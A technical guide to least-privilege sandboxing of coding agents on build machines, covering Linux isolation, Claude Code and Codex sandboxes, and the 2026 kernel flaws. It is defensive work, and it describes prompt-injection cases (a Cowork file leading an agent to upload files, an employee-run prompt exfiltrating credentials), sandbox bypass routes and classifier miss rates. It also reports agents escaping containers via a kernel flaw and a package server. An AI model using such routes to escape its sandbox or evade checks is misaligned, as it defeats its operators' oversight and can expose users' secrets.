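# Least-privilege sandboxing for coding agents on build machines

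## What an agent with a shell can reach on a build machine

A coding agent is a large language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files and run shell commands in a loop until it finishes a task. A shell is a text interface through which a person or program starts other programs. Agents do much of their work on a build host, the machine that compiles, packages and tests source code. The build host may be a company server, a developer's own laptop, or a hosted runner that a service such as GitHub provides for one job.

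By default, an agent's commands run under the account of whoever started it and can reach everything that account can reach. A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can use. Least-privilege sandboxing sets those limits for each task, so that a single run, from checking out the code to proposing a change, has only the access it needs and only for as long as it needs it. This is hard to do on build machines because the work there consists largely of running code that nobody on the team has read.

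### Why building means running arbitrary code

A build tool reads the project's configuration, downloads the libraries listed there, runs whatever scripts the project and the libraries supply, and compiles the result. The tests run next, and they are programs too. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes how, once the tests pass, automation can push the finished package to a central store and more automation can deploy it. A build host can therefore run unread code while producing software that customers rely on.

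The software consultancy VirtusLab lists the places in a repository where code runs during ordinary work: git hooks (scripts that git runs at events such as a commit), build scripts, test runners, and package installation scripts. An agent can edit those in its own project. If it breaks a hook, the damage may appear a week later, when the developer commits something unrelated, and by then hardly anyone will connect it with the agent.

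A list of approved commands does not help much here. An agent on a Python project has to run `pytest` to test its code, and one on a JavaScript project has to run `npm install` to fetch packages. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of tests by the company's red team (staff who attack systems to find their weak points). It treats such commands as equivalent to arbitrary command execution once an attacker can influence the agent's input. A second model that reviews each command also tends to approve these commands, since they are what a developer would type.

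### What the shell inherits

A program running under the developer's account can read the whole home directory, including other projects, browser profiles, SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and the tokens that cloud tools keep in a settings folder. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also mentions the files of passwords and keys that are often kept in the project folder itself, so a sandbox that exposes only the project may still expose secrets.

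An agent with a shell can read any secrets in its environment variables, the named values that a process passes on to each program it starts, because any process can list its own variables. The usual advice to keep secrets there so that they are never written to disk is wrong when an agent shares the environment, though it is reasonable when only your own code runs there. NVIDIA's testers also found credentials in command histories and in files where command-line tools cache their logins. When network limits kept the testers from sending secrets out directly, they could often still get the secrets through the agent's chat replies.

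Write access lets an agent cause harm after its run ends. A shell runs certain startup files at the beginning of every session and looks for programs in certain folders of the home directory. If the agent changes either, the change can take effect in a later session that no sandbox covers.

Many build hosts also run Docker, a program that builds and starts containers, which are groups of processes with a restricted view of the system. It relies on a background service, the Docker daemon, which normally runs with root (administrator) powers and receives commands through a special file called the control socket. Docker's documentation warns that only trusted users should control the daemon, because anyone who controls it can start a container with access to the host's entire file system and change that file system without restriction. An agent with access to the socket of such a daemon therefore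 has root access to the host for practical purposes, whatever the permissions on individual files. Teams grant that access because their builds produce container images. Docker offers a rootless mode, which runs the daemon without root powers, but an administrator has to choose it.

A build host needs to contact the code server, the package server and perhaps a test database, so it usually sits on an internal network where an agent can reach all of these and many other services. Internal services often require little proof of identity from callers on the same network. Firewalls give only limited protection. If an administrator exposes the Docker daemon's API over the network, containers on the host may be able to reach it even when a firewall blocks other machines.

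Build hosts keep downloaded packages and compiled code in shared caches to speed up later builds. If an agent can write to a cache that a release build later reads, it can alter the release without changing its source code. A long-lived sandbox also accumulates credentials and code from earlier projects, which later runs can read. NVIDIA recommends destroying the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines.

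### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles for systems that guard data. The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle is primarily meant to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than from attacks. It also reduces the number of programs to audit when investigating how a privilege was misused.

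Two of the other principles matter almost as much on a build host. Fail-safe defaults means denying access unless it is explicitly permitted, so anything the designer forgot stays closed. A mistake in a list of permissions usually gets noticed because it blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions leaves something open and never shows up in normal use. Least common mechanism means sharing as little machinery between users as possible, because every shared part is a possible path from one user to another. These parts include the shared cache and the kernel, the core of the operating system.

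Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the developer of a phone app knows its purpose in advance and can declare its permissions once, whereas an agent's purpose comes from the user's request. In their example, the user asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but its context now holds text from the page that strangers may have written. Wiping the context before setting new permissions would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned.

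Least privilege is easier to apply to build work than to browsing because build jobs resemble each other. Most runs need the source code, a compiler, packages and some scratch space, and hardly any need the developer's SSH keys.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true" story about a compiler with too much authority at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

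The compiler carried both the user's authority and its own, and the system offered no way to mark which one a particular write relied on. Hardy considers several repairs. Checking for the billing file's name misses every other sensitive file in the directory, and banning the whole directory blocks legitimate output. Tymshare added a system function for choosing between the two authorities, then found applications that needed more than two. Hardy instead proposes capabilities, tokens that both name a file and carry the right to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file has none to pass to the compiler. On a build host, this means giving a run the particular directories and services it needs, instead of a powerful account and instructions on how to use it.

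A coding agent is a deputy of this kind because it holds the developer's authority and reads text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool output that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a CV containing a hidden instruction for a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. On a build machine, the injected text may be in a pull request, an old commit message, or an instruction file that agents read when they start work on a project.

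David C's main point is that prompt injection cannot be fixed the way SQL injection can. In SQL injection, an older attack, the contents of a web form run as a database command. Developers can prevent this by passing the data separately from the command, so that the database cannot run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because instructions and data form a single sequence of tokens from which it predicts the next. Special training and clear marking of untrusted text make attacks harder but do not separate instructions from data. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to focus on limiting what it can do.

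An agent also cannot simply ignore every instruction it finds in a file. As Christodorescu and colleagues note, users often want the agent to pick up instructions as it works, and an agent that disregarded a project's build notes would be of little use. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and how much it changes the task, but agents have poor information about who wrote it.

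### Four sources of harm

A run can go wrong without prompt injection, which gets most of the attention. The simplest cause is the agent's own mistake. VirtusLab mentions developers whose agents deleted the wrong directory, and others whose agents found cloud credentials and started paid servers without being asked. These anecdotes are believable, since people also delete the wrong directory by mistake, but they don't show how often agents do such things.

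A malicious dependency is a package that contains harmful code, added by its author or by someone who took over the author's account. The code runs as an ordinary process during installation or the first test, without the model evaluating it, so training the model to resist injection doesn't help once installation starts. The package would do the same harm in a build without an agent, but agents can bring it in faster because they install packages readily and nobody reviews each one.

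The remaining source is a capable model that pursues its task by an unintended route without having been deceived or made a mistake. When a download is blocked, for example, it finds a way around the block that its operators never considered. NVIDIA notes in a post on the layers of agent software that the abilities that let agents solve problems creatively also help them find paths not anticipated in their instructions. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got out through the company's own package server. A sandbox has to be stronger against such a model than against mistakes, because the model can search patiently and skillfully for gaps that a mistake would hit only by chance.

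### Why the operating system has to enforce the limit

The easiest limit to add is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to avoid anything risky. NVIDIA's red team met this safeguard more often than any other and routinely defeated it. Most of the agents it tested were chat assistants, but the safeguard fails for a reason that also applies to coding agents. Christodorescu and colleagues explain it using the trusted computing base, the components on which the security of everything else depends. Traditionally these are hardware and kernels, which behave predictably. A model that correctly refuses 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can search for inputs that make it fail. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that written security guidance for personal assistants works only through the model,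 so text that arrives later can override it.

Checks in the agent program are firmer because ordinary code enforces them, but they cover only the command that the agent submits. The agent program can't monitor the programs that command starts, or any programs they start in turn. Prompts that ask the user to approve each command have the same limitation, and users get used to clicking yes.

A process must go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection. The kernel can apply the same rule whether the request began with the model, a test script or a package five levels down in the dependency tree. This check doesn't depend on the prompt, so no prompt wording can bypass it.

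This argument also has limits. Kernels have bugs, and they enforce a rule as written, regardless of purpose, so a permitted upload to a permitted server goes through whatever it contains. The agent must also be unable to change the rule. NVIDIA wants the agent's configuration files locked even inside the project, with no exceptions the user can approve, because hooks and helper programs listed there often start outside the sandbox.

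### The parts that Linux provides

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or start a process. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* defines it as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". The other parts all work by changing what happens when a process makes a system call.

**Namespaces** give a group of processes what looks like their own copy of a system-wide resource. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including those for mount points (which determine the visible file tree), process numbers, network devices and user identities. Creating any type except a user namespace requires administrator powers. Since Linux 3.8, an ordinary user has been able to create a user namespace and hold administrator powers inside it. Sandboxes that run without root depend on this, but it also lets ordinary users exercise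 kernel code otherwise open only to administrators.

**Seccomp filters** are small programs that check each system call's number and arguments before the kernel carries it out. They cannot follow pointers, and a file name reaches the kernel as a pointer, so a filter can block opening files in general but not a specific file by name. The Linux kernel documentation states that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox". Filtering is meant to reduce the part of the kernel that a hostile program can reach.

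**Landlock** lets a process without special rights restrict its own access to files by listing directories and what it may do beneath each (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). Newer versions add rules for network ports, individual administrator powers and the creation of namespaces. Any process that the restricted process then starts inherits the restrictions, and can add to them but never remove them. This suits an agent well, because the program that launches its shell can apply the rules first. Network rules specify ports, not addresses, so allowing connections on the HTTPS port allows them to every web server the host can reach. The available rules also depend on the kernel version, and the recommended code silently drops those that an older kernel lacks, so the same sandbox may protect less on an old build host without reporting an error.

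**Containers** combine namespaces with control groups, which cap memory and processor use, and a reduced set of administrator privileges. A container has its own programs and libraries but shares the host kernel with every other container on the machine. Docker says that its default settings "may provide incomplete isolation", either alone or in combination with kernel flaws.

**Virtual machines** are simulated computers, each with its own kernel. Code inside one makes system calls to that kernel, so an attacker who compromises it still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines because agents execute arbitrary code by design. It says the overhead is often modest compared with that of the model calls, but gives no figures. A virtual machine doesn't protect what people put inside it, so the separate kernel helps very little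 if an administrator shares the host's whole file system with it.

### Which limit helps against which harm

| Limit | Agent's mistake | Prompt injection | Malicious dependency | Unintended route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access only to needed files | Confines deletions to the project | Keeps other files out of reach | Covers install scripts and tests too | Closes routes through files |
| Contact only with listed addresses | Prevents some stray requests | Blocks most ways of sending data out | Cuts the code off from its author | Fails if a listed service leads onward |
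| No secrets inside the sandbox | Prevents unasked use of accounts | Leaves no keys to steal | Leaves no keys to steal | Removes borrowed authority |
| Packages only from a vetted source | Catches some wrong packages | Stops installs from arbitrary addresses | Can stop the code before it runs | The source can itself become a route |
| A separate kernel | Seldom matters | Contains attacks on the kernel | Contains attacks on the kernel | Matters more as models grow more skilled |

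NVIDIA calls three controls mandatory: network limits, a block on writes outside the project, and a block on writes to the agent's configuration. It only recommends virtual machines and keeping secrets away from the agent. This ranking makes sense for prompt injection, the threat NVIDIA addresses, and its testers report that strict network limits slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. The ranking looks too lenient for a malicious dependency or a very capable model, because either can run code that attacks the kernel directly and can use any credential within reach on a service that the network rules allow.

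An agent can stay within all of these limits and still put a flaw into the source code it is allowed to edit, because none of them covers the content of its changes. NVIDIA leaves that risk to the user, and VirtusLab leaves it to the review and testing that human-written code already needs.

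## How Claude Code confines shell commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run each shell command in a sandbox that limits which files the command can change and which servers it can contact. As of October 2026, the sandbox is off by default, and a developer turns it on by typing `/sandbox` or editing a settings file. It is not available on native Windows, where commands run with the user's full access.

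### One command on Linux

When the model asks to run a command such as `npm install`, Claude Code first compares the command's text with its permission rules, which can block the command or require the user's approval. If the user has chosen the sandbox's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without approval.

Claude Code then launches the command through bubblewrap, an open-source tool that creates sandboxes without administrator privileges. Bubblewrap creates a set of namespaces and builds a file tree in which most of the disk is present but read-only. The command can write to the project directory, a temporary directory reserved for that user, and any directories the user has added. A write anywhere else fails. Every process that npm starts gets the same file tree.

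This restriction breaks some ordinary work. For example, npm keeps a download cache in the home directory, so a user may have to add the cache directory to the writable list. Anthropic prefers this to running npm outside the sandbox, though it lets the run alter a cache that other projects use.

Some files inside the project directory stay read-only too. They include Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files, the settings folders of two common code editors, and git's hooks and configuration. Otherwise, Claude Code or another program could later load one of these files and run its contents outside the sandbox. The rest of the `.git` folder stays writable so that the agent can commit its work. If a protected file doesn't exist yet, the sandbox puts an empty read-only file there while the command runs. Users can't exempt individual paths without switching off file isolation entirely.

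The command also gets its own network namespace, which has no connection to the machine's network. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox to make connections on the command's behalf. A small relay program called socat carries traffic to the proxy over a Unix socket, a special file through which two programs on the same machine exchange data. Claude Code sets the standard proxy environment variables, so npm, curl and git over HTTPS use the proxy without changes.

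The proxy compares the host name in each request with a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. When npm first tries to contact `registry.npmjs.org`, the connection waits while Claude Code asks the user. A plain "yes" allows the host for the rest of the session, and another option saves it for future sessions. The proxy then looks up the address and refuses names that resolve only to the machine itself or to the special address that provides credentials on cloud servers. It does connect to allowed names on a company's internal network, so other machines on a build server's network become reachable once somebody adds them to the list.

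A program that ignores the proxy environment variables gets no connection. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers therefore fail even when their host is on the allowlist, which is a nuisance for tests that need a database. This is the safe way to fail, though, because a malicious install script can't bypass the proxy by ignoring the variables.

A network namespace doesn't block sockets that exist as files, such as Docker's control socket. An optional seccomp filter blocks them, but users may have to install it separately from bubblewrap and socat. A build host that runs Docker should have the filter, because control of the Docker daemon can give a process root access to the host.

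On macOS, which has no namespaces, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in sandbox framework. Seatbelt applies the same kind of write limits and by default blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. Some operations behave differently on the two systems. For example, Git over SSH works in the Linux sandbox once the host is on the list but fails on macOS.

### Why each limit needs the other

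If a sandbox limits files but leaves the network open, a hostile script can send out whatever it can read, such as SSH keys. If it limits the network but leaves files open, the script can change a shell startup file or Claude Code's settings, and the next program to load that file runs with network access. Claude Code lets users switch off file isolation and keep the domain list, but Anthropic advises this only for workloads that the user trusts not to widen their own access, which excludes most package installations.

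The file limit is weaker than the network limit by default, because it restricts writing much more than reading. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, said that a compromised Claude Code could not steal the user's SSH keys. Under the current defaults, a sandboxed command can read those keys and nearly everything else on the disk, and only the network limit stops it from sending them elsewhere. Allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` removes most of that protection, because anyone can open an account there and receive uploads.

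Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to hide. Commands also inherit environment variables, including any credentials set there, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Users can deny individual files and variables, or turn on a setting that hides the home directory and other places where people keep files. They can also give commands a placeholder and have the proxy substitute the real secret, a form of credential proxy. On a build host, it makes sense to hide the home directory first and then restore the few paths the build needs.

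### What the approval figures measure

Before the sandbox was added, Claude Code let the model read files freely but asked users to approve writes, shell commands and network access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts, based on usage data sent back by the product. Anthropic calls this problem approval fatigue, because people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%.

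The 93% approval rate doesn't establish fatigue on its own, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and an attentive user would also approve most prompts. The share of dangerous commands that people approve would settle the question, but Anthropic hasn't reported it. The company offers looser evidence, saying that fatigue appeared within weeks of launch. It also found that experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but interrupt the agent more. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step. Watching for trouble gets harder as the agent's commands grow longer and people run several agents at once.

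The 84% reduction in prompts measures convenience at one AI company, not how many attacks or accidents the sandbox stopped. Switching off all approvals would eliminate the prompts without making anyone safer. People may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, but Anthropic gives no data on that.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One of its steps was to send the contents of a cloud credentials file to an outside server. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of them. Checks for departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access work in this situation.

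The sandbox's default settings would have been a weak defense here. They let commands read the credentials file, and in an ordinary interactive session the proxy would have prompted the deceived employee to allow or deny the new address. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes the proxy block unlisted hosts without prompting. It suits build hosts well because the list of servers a build needs is short and fairly stable.

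Anthropic has also tried replacing the person with a second model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions that the permission rules don't already cover, and it decides whether the user authorized them. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for three sets of actions:

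| Actions tested | Number | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% wrongly |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Let 17% through |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Let 5.7% through |

The sample has only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise skip approvals and says it may be worse for those who check every action carefully. That seems right, and it also means the classifier belongs inside a sandbox and can't replace one.

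### Where the sandbox stops

The sandbox covers only shell commands. The model's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run in Claude Code's own process and follow permission rules. If a user hides a file from shell commands, the model may still be able to open it with the Read tool, and the sandbox's domain list doesn't restrict the web-fetching tool. Hooks (commands that Claude Code runs at set events) and local MCP servers (helper programs that give an agent extra tools) run with the user's full access. To confine these as well, Anthropic suggests running the entire Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its open-source sandbox runtime. Anthropic points out that the outer sandbox must still let the process contact the model's provider, so its domain list can't be empty.

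Attackers can use even that one necessary domain to steal files. Anthropic describes a case involving Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which at the time could contact Anthropic's API. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. The company now treats allowing a domain as permitting everything a program can do there, which is a much better way to review a domain list than asking whether a site is reputable.

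The Claude Code proxy checks the host name that a program supplies but, by default, doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Some hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a program can name an allowed site and then request a different one. An organization can prevent this by supplying its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

Claude Code lets users exempt some commands from the sandbox. Docker, for example, doesn't work inside it, so a team that needs Docker has to list the relevant commands as exceptions. An exempt command runs with the user's full access. A broad exception is risky even if the tool is trustworthy, because `docker compose` follows instructions in a project file that the agent can edit first. Anthropic advises using narrow patterns. Claude Code won't apply an exception to a line that chains an exempt command with an unlisted one, but it checks only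 the text of the line, not what the tool does when it runs.

The agent can also retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. In the ordinary manual mode the user has to approve the retry, while in auto mode the classifier decides. If the user has turned off permission checks, the retry runs without review. A standing rule that allows a command also covers its retry, so a developer who has approved all `curl` commands has also approved them outside the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false disables these retries.

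The easiest gap to miss appears when the sandbox can't start. If bubblewrap is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs the commands without a sandbox. A team can enable the sandbox on all its build hosts and have no protection on one machine that lacks a package. With `failIfUnavailable` set to true, Claude Code exits instead. Anthropic gives administrators this configuration for enforcing the sandbox across an organization:

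```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

Administrators should put these lines in managed settings, which developers can't override. In current versions, this also makes Claude Code ignore repository settings that would loosen the sandbox, which is good protection against a hostile repository. Developers can still weaken the sandbox, because Claude Code accepts command exceptions and extra writable directories from their personal settings, and Anthropic offers no way to lock most of these.

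### How Codex compares

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses much the same mechanisms with stricter defaults. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. *Agent approvals & security* says that commands start with no network access and can write only to the workspace, which includes temporary directories.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
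| Sandbox at first start | Off | On |
| Linux | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | A Windows sandbox |
| Network in the default sandbox | Proxy asks about each new domain | Off |
| Git data in the project | Hooks and configuration locked | All of `.git` locked |

Claude Code keeps its proxy in place and controls network access one domain at a time. Codex is less restrictive once the network is turned on, because its domain filter is a separate feature that is off by default. Without that filter, commands can connect to any address. A developer who enables the network to make `npm install` work may not realize that this also lets commands reach every other server.

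Locking the whole `.git` folder stops an agent from making an ordinary commit inside the sandbox, so it has to request approval or leave the commit to the user. Claude Code's narrower lock is more practical for unattended runs, provided the list of dangerous files inside `.git` is complete.

Neither product blocks reads outside the workspace by default. Codex users can write a permission profile that denies these reads, except for the system files that common tools need. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives a ready-made example, though permission profiles were still in beta in July 2026.

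The two products also behave differently when they can't enforce a rule. On macOS, Codex does not run the command. On Linux, it rejects combinations of file rules that it can't apply, and if bubblewrap is missing, it falls back on a bundled helper and shows a warning. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) records further tightening by the end of August 2026, including the removal of `--full-auto`, a shortcut that many build scripts had used to run Codex without prompts. Older guides that recommend it are out of date.

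OpenAI's hosted version of Codex instead installs dependencies in a setup phase, which has network access and any secrets it needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user allows otherwise. This suits build work well because most packages are known before the agent starts, but it's less convenient when the task is to add a new package.

### Files that other programs run later

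In July 2026, researchers at Pillar Security found that agents in several products stayed inside their sandboxes but wrote files that trusted programs on the host later acted on (Smith, *Codex Sandbox Escapes Show Why Agent Guardrails Can't Live Inside the Agent*, 2026). NVIDIA's remedy is to ban agents from writing to configuration files, wherever the files are.

Claude Code applies this rule to shell commands by protecting certain files, and Codex does so by locking certain folders. These protections can't cover everything that runs later, because changing build scripts and tests is part of the agent's job. OpenAI warns that other tools or users may execute such files outside the original sandbox. A build script that an agent has edited should therefore run in a sandbox until someone has reviewed the change. Developers often check the agent's work by running the tests unsandboxed in their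 own terminal.

Write protection also doesn't help when a repository already contains a harmful configuration. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, opening the project ran a hook from its settings file. Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement before it reads or runs a project's configuration.

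NVIDIA recommends six controls besides its three mandatory ones. The table compares all nine with Claude Code's sandbox once a user has turned it on.

| NVIDIA's control | Status | Claude Code's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Network access only to known-good places | Required | Yes, though users can approve new domains |
| No writes outside the workspace | Required | Yes, apart from a temporary directory |
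| No writes to configuration files | Required | Yes, for shell commands |
| No reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Optional |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | No, needs an outer sandbox |
| A kernel separate from the host's | Recommended | No, needs a virtual machine |
| Fresh approval each time an action breaks a limit | Recommended | Partly, as one "yes" allows a domain for the session |
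| Keep secrets away from the agent and insert them when needed | Recommended | Optional |
| Clear out old code and secrets regularly | Recommended | Left to the user |

NVIDIA suggests arranging the rules in tiers. The top tier is a company-wide list of forbidden files that no user can override. The second lets the agent read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. The third allows specific exceptions, such as reading the one SSH key that a code server requires. Everything else is denied unless a person approves it case by case. Claude Code's managed settings can express most of this, but the main gap is that they can't stop developers from adding their own exceptions.

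Neither bubblewrap nor Seatbelt provides the separate kernel that NVIDIA recommends, so a flaw in the host's kernel could let a command escape the sandbox, as Anthropic acknowledges. Bubblewrap depends on user namespaces, which Ubuntu has restricted since version 24.04, so an administrator may have to grant bubblewrap an exception before the sandbox will start.

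## Why the Linux kernel flaws of 2026 made host patching urgent

The host kernel enforces every limit that Claude Code and Codex place on a Linux command, and during 2026 that enforcement became harder to rely on. In the two weeks from 29 April, researchers published three sets of kernel flaws that let an ordinary user become root. In October, a single automated search by OpenAI found 948 such flaws. They are usually called local privilege escalation flaws, "local" because the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. That requirement is a real obstacle on many servers but hardly one on a build host, where anyone whose package the build installs can run programs.

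### How one flaw can undo every container

The kernel keeps a record of each process's user, administrator powers and namespaces, and checks it when the process makes a system call. These records are most of what isolates a container, so a process that can make the kernel change the wrong piece of memory may be able to escape. Every container on the machine shares the same kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can read the other containers' files, steal their secrets and alter what they build.

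The flaws of spring 2026 involved the page cache, the memory in which the kernel keeps recently used files. Processes that read the same file normally share one cached copy, even when they run in different containers started from the same image. A process with read-only access shouldn't be able to change that copy, but the flaws let an ordinary user alter the cached copy of a program that runs with root privileges. Bubblewrap's read-only file tree doesn't prevent this, because the kernel enforces the read-only restriction when a process requests a write to a file, and the flaws let a process change the cached copy without such a request.

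Becoming root inside a container doesn't always mean becoming root on the host. A Red Hat engineer tried the first of the flaws, Copy Fail, inside a container on OpenShift, the company's container platform. He became root in the container almost immediately but couldn't reach the host, because OpenShift places several other restrictions on each container. His test doesn't prove that nobody could break out, but it is a good reason to keep those restrictions.

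### Three disclosures in two weeks

Copy Fail became public on 29 April. According to Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-hunting programs, the security firm Theori had found it in about an hour using an AI system and one prompt. The faulty code was about nine years old, and one short exploit worked on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) and SUSE.

Attackers were using Copy Fail within days. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026) shows that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on 1 May added it to its catalog of flaws under active attack, with a deadline of 15 May. According to CyberInsider, the deadline binds only federal civilian agencies, but CISA urged everyone else to prioritize the fix too.

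The fix predated the announcement of the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, is dated 22 April and describes the fix. Anyone who followed kernel changes closely therefore had a week's head start on administrators who learned of the flaw from the announcement.

Copy Fail led Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, to look for similar mistakes. On 30 April he reported Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the networking components that handle IPsec, which encrypts traffic between networks, and RxRPC, a protocol used by the Andrew File System (AFS). Kim and the developers planned to keep the details secret until 12 May, but details came out on 7 May. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that a developer called Trevor, who knew nothing of the agreement and used no AI, spotted the IPsec flaw in a public code change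 and published it. Kim then released his own write-up before the distributions had full patches.

Dirty Frag let local users gain root on most distributions. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026) lists recent releases of Fedora, AlmaLinux, Ubuntu, CentOS Stream, openSUSE and RHEL as affected. By 12 May, the kernel developers had released stable versions 7.0.6 and 6.18.29 with the second of the two fixes, according to a report from the Linux news site LWN cited in Tux Machines' *'Tech' Media Keeps Hyping Up Local Privilege Escalation* (2026). Microsoft saw a small number of attacks that might have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*.

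Fragnesia followed on 13 May. It lies in the same IPsec code as Dirty Frag, and Solar Designer (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, passed on Kim's analysis that the Dirty Frag fix of 5 May had accidentally activated this path. Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)* confirms that the Dirty Frag patches did not cover it, so administrators who had installed them the week before were exposed again. It also confirms that a working exploit was public, though nobody had reported attacks. A developer submitted a fix on 13 May. Red Hat's bulletin on the whole group of flaws, *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026), was still marked as ongoing on 21 May, and the company later finished releasing fixes for all its affected products.

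Even with Fragnesia, waiting a few weeks to patch was not safer in this case, because a host that skipped the first fix stayed open to Dirty Frag, which already had a public exploit. Fragnesia is a better reason to plan for second and third rounds of patching. DirtyClone, a further flaw in the same components, received its public record on 23 May, and Ubuntu released its first updates for it on 2 June (Stanescu, 2026, *DirtyClone Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available*). An Ubuntu administrator who relied on patches alone thus had four named problems to fix in five weeks.

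The next serious flaw, CVE-2026-53362, was in different code, which reassembles IPv6 packets. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) warns that a user inside a container could escape to the host and become root there. The escape also bypassed SELinux, whose access rules apply even to root. iTnews reports that in July, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation used this flaw, which was already public, to gain root on the worker node that hosted their container.

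| Flaw | Public in 2026 | Part of the kernel | Progress of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | 29 April | Encryption service for programs | Public record by 22 April |
| Dirty Frag | 7 May | IPsec and RxRPC | First fix 5 May, second in stable kernels by 12 May |
| Fragnesia | 13 May | IPsec | Submitted 13 May |
| DirtyClone | 23 May | Same components as Dirty Frag | Ubuntu updates from 2 June |
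| CVE-2026-53362 | 1 July | IPv6 packet reassembly | All Red Hat fixes out by 14 July |

### Why networking code keeps failing

Most of these flaws are in networking code, and programs reach the encryption service behind Copy Fail through a socket, as they would a network connection. The main reason is that the kernel often avoids copying data in networking code to save time. When a program sends a file over an encrypted connection, the kernel could copy the file's contents from the page cache into a separate buffer and encrypt them there, but it often lets the network code work with the cached page directly.

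This is harmless as long as the network code only reads the page. But encryption and decryption can also run "in place", overwriting the input with the result. If the code fails to track that the page belongs to a file, it overwrites the file's cached copy, regardless of who requested the operation. Antiy's *The “Three-Body” Balance of Encryption Mechanism, Performance and System Security* traces Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia to this pattern, along with Dirty Pipe, a well-known flaw from 2022.

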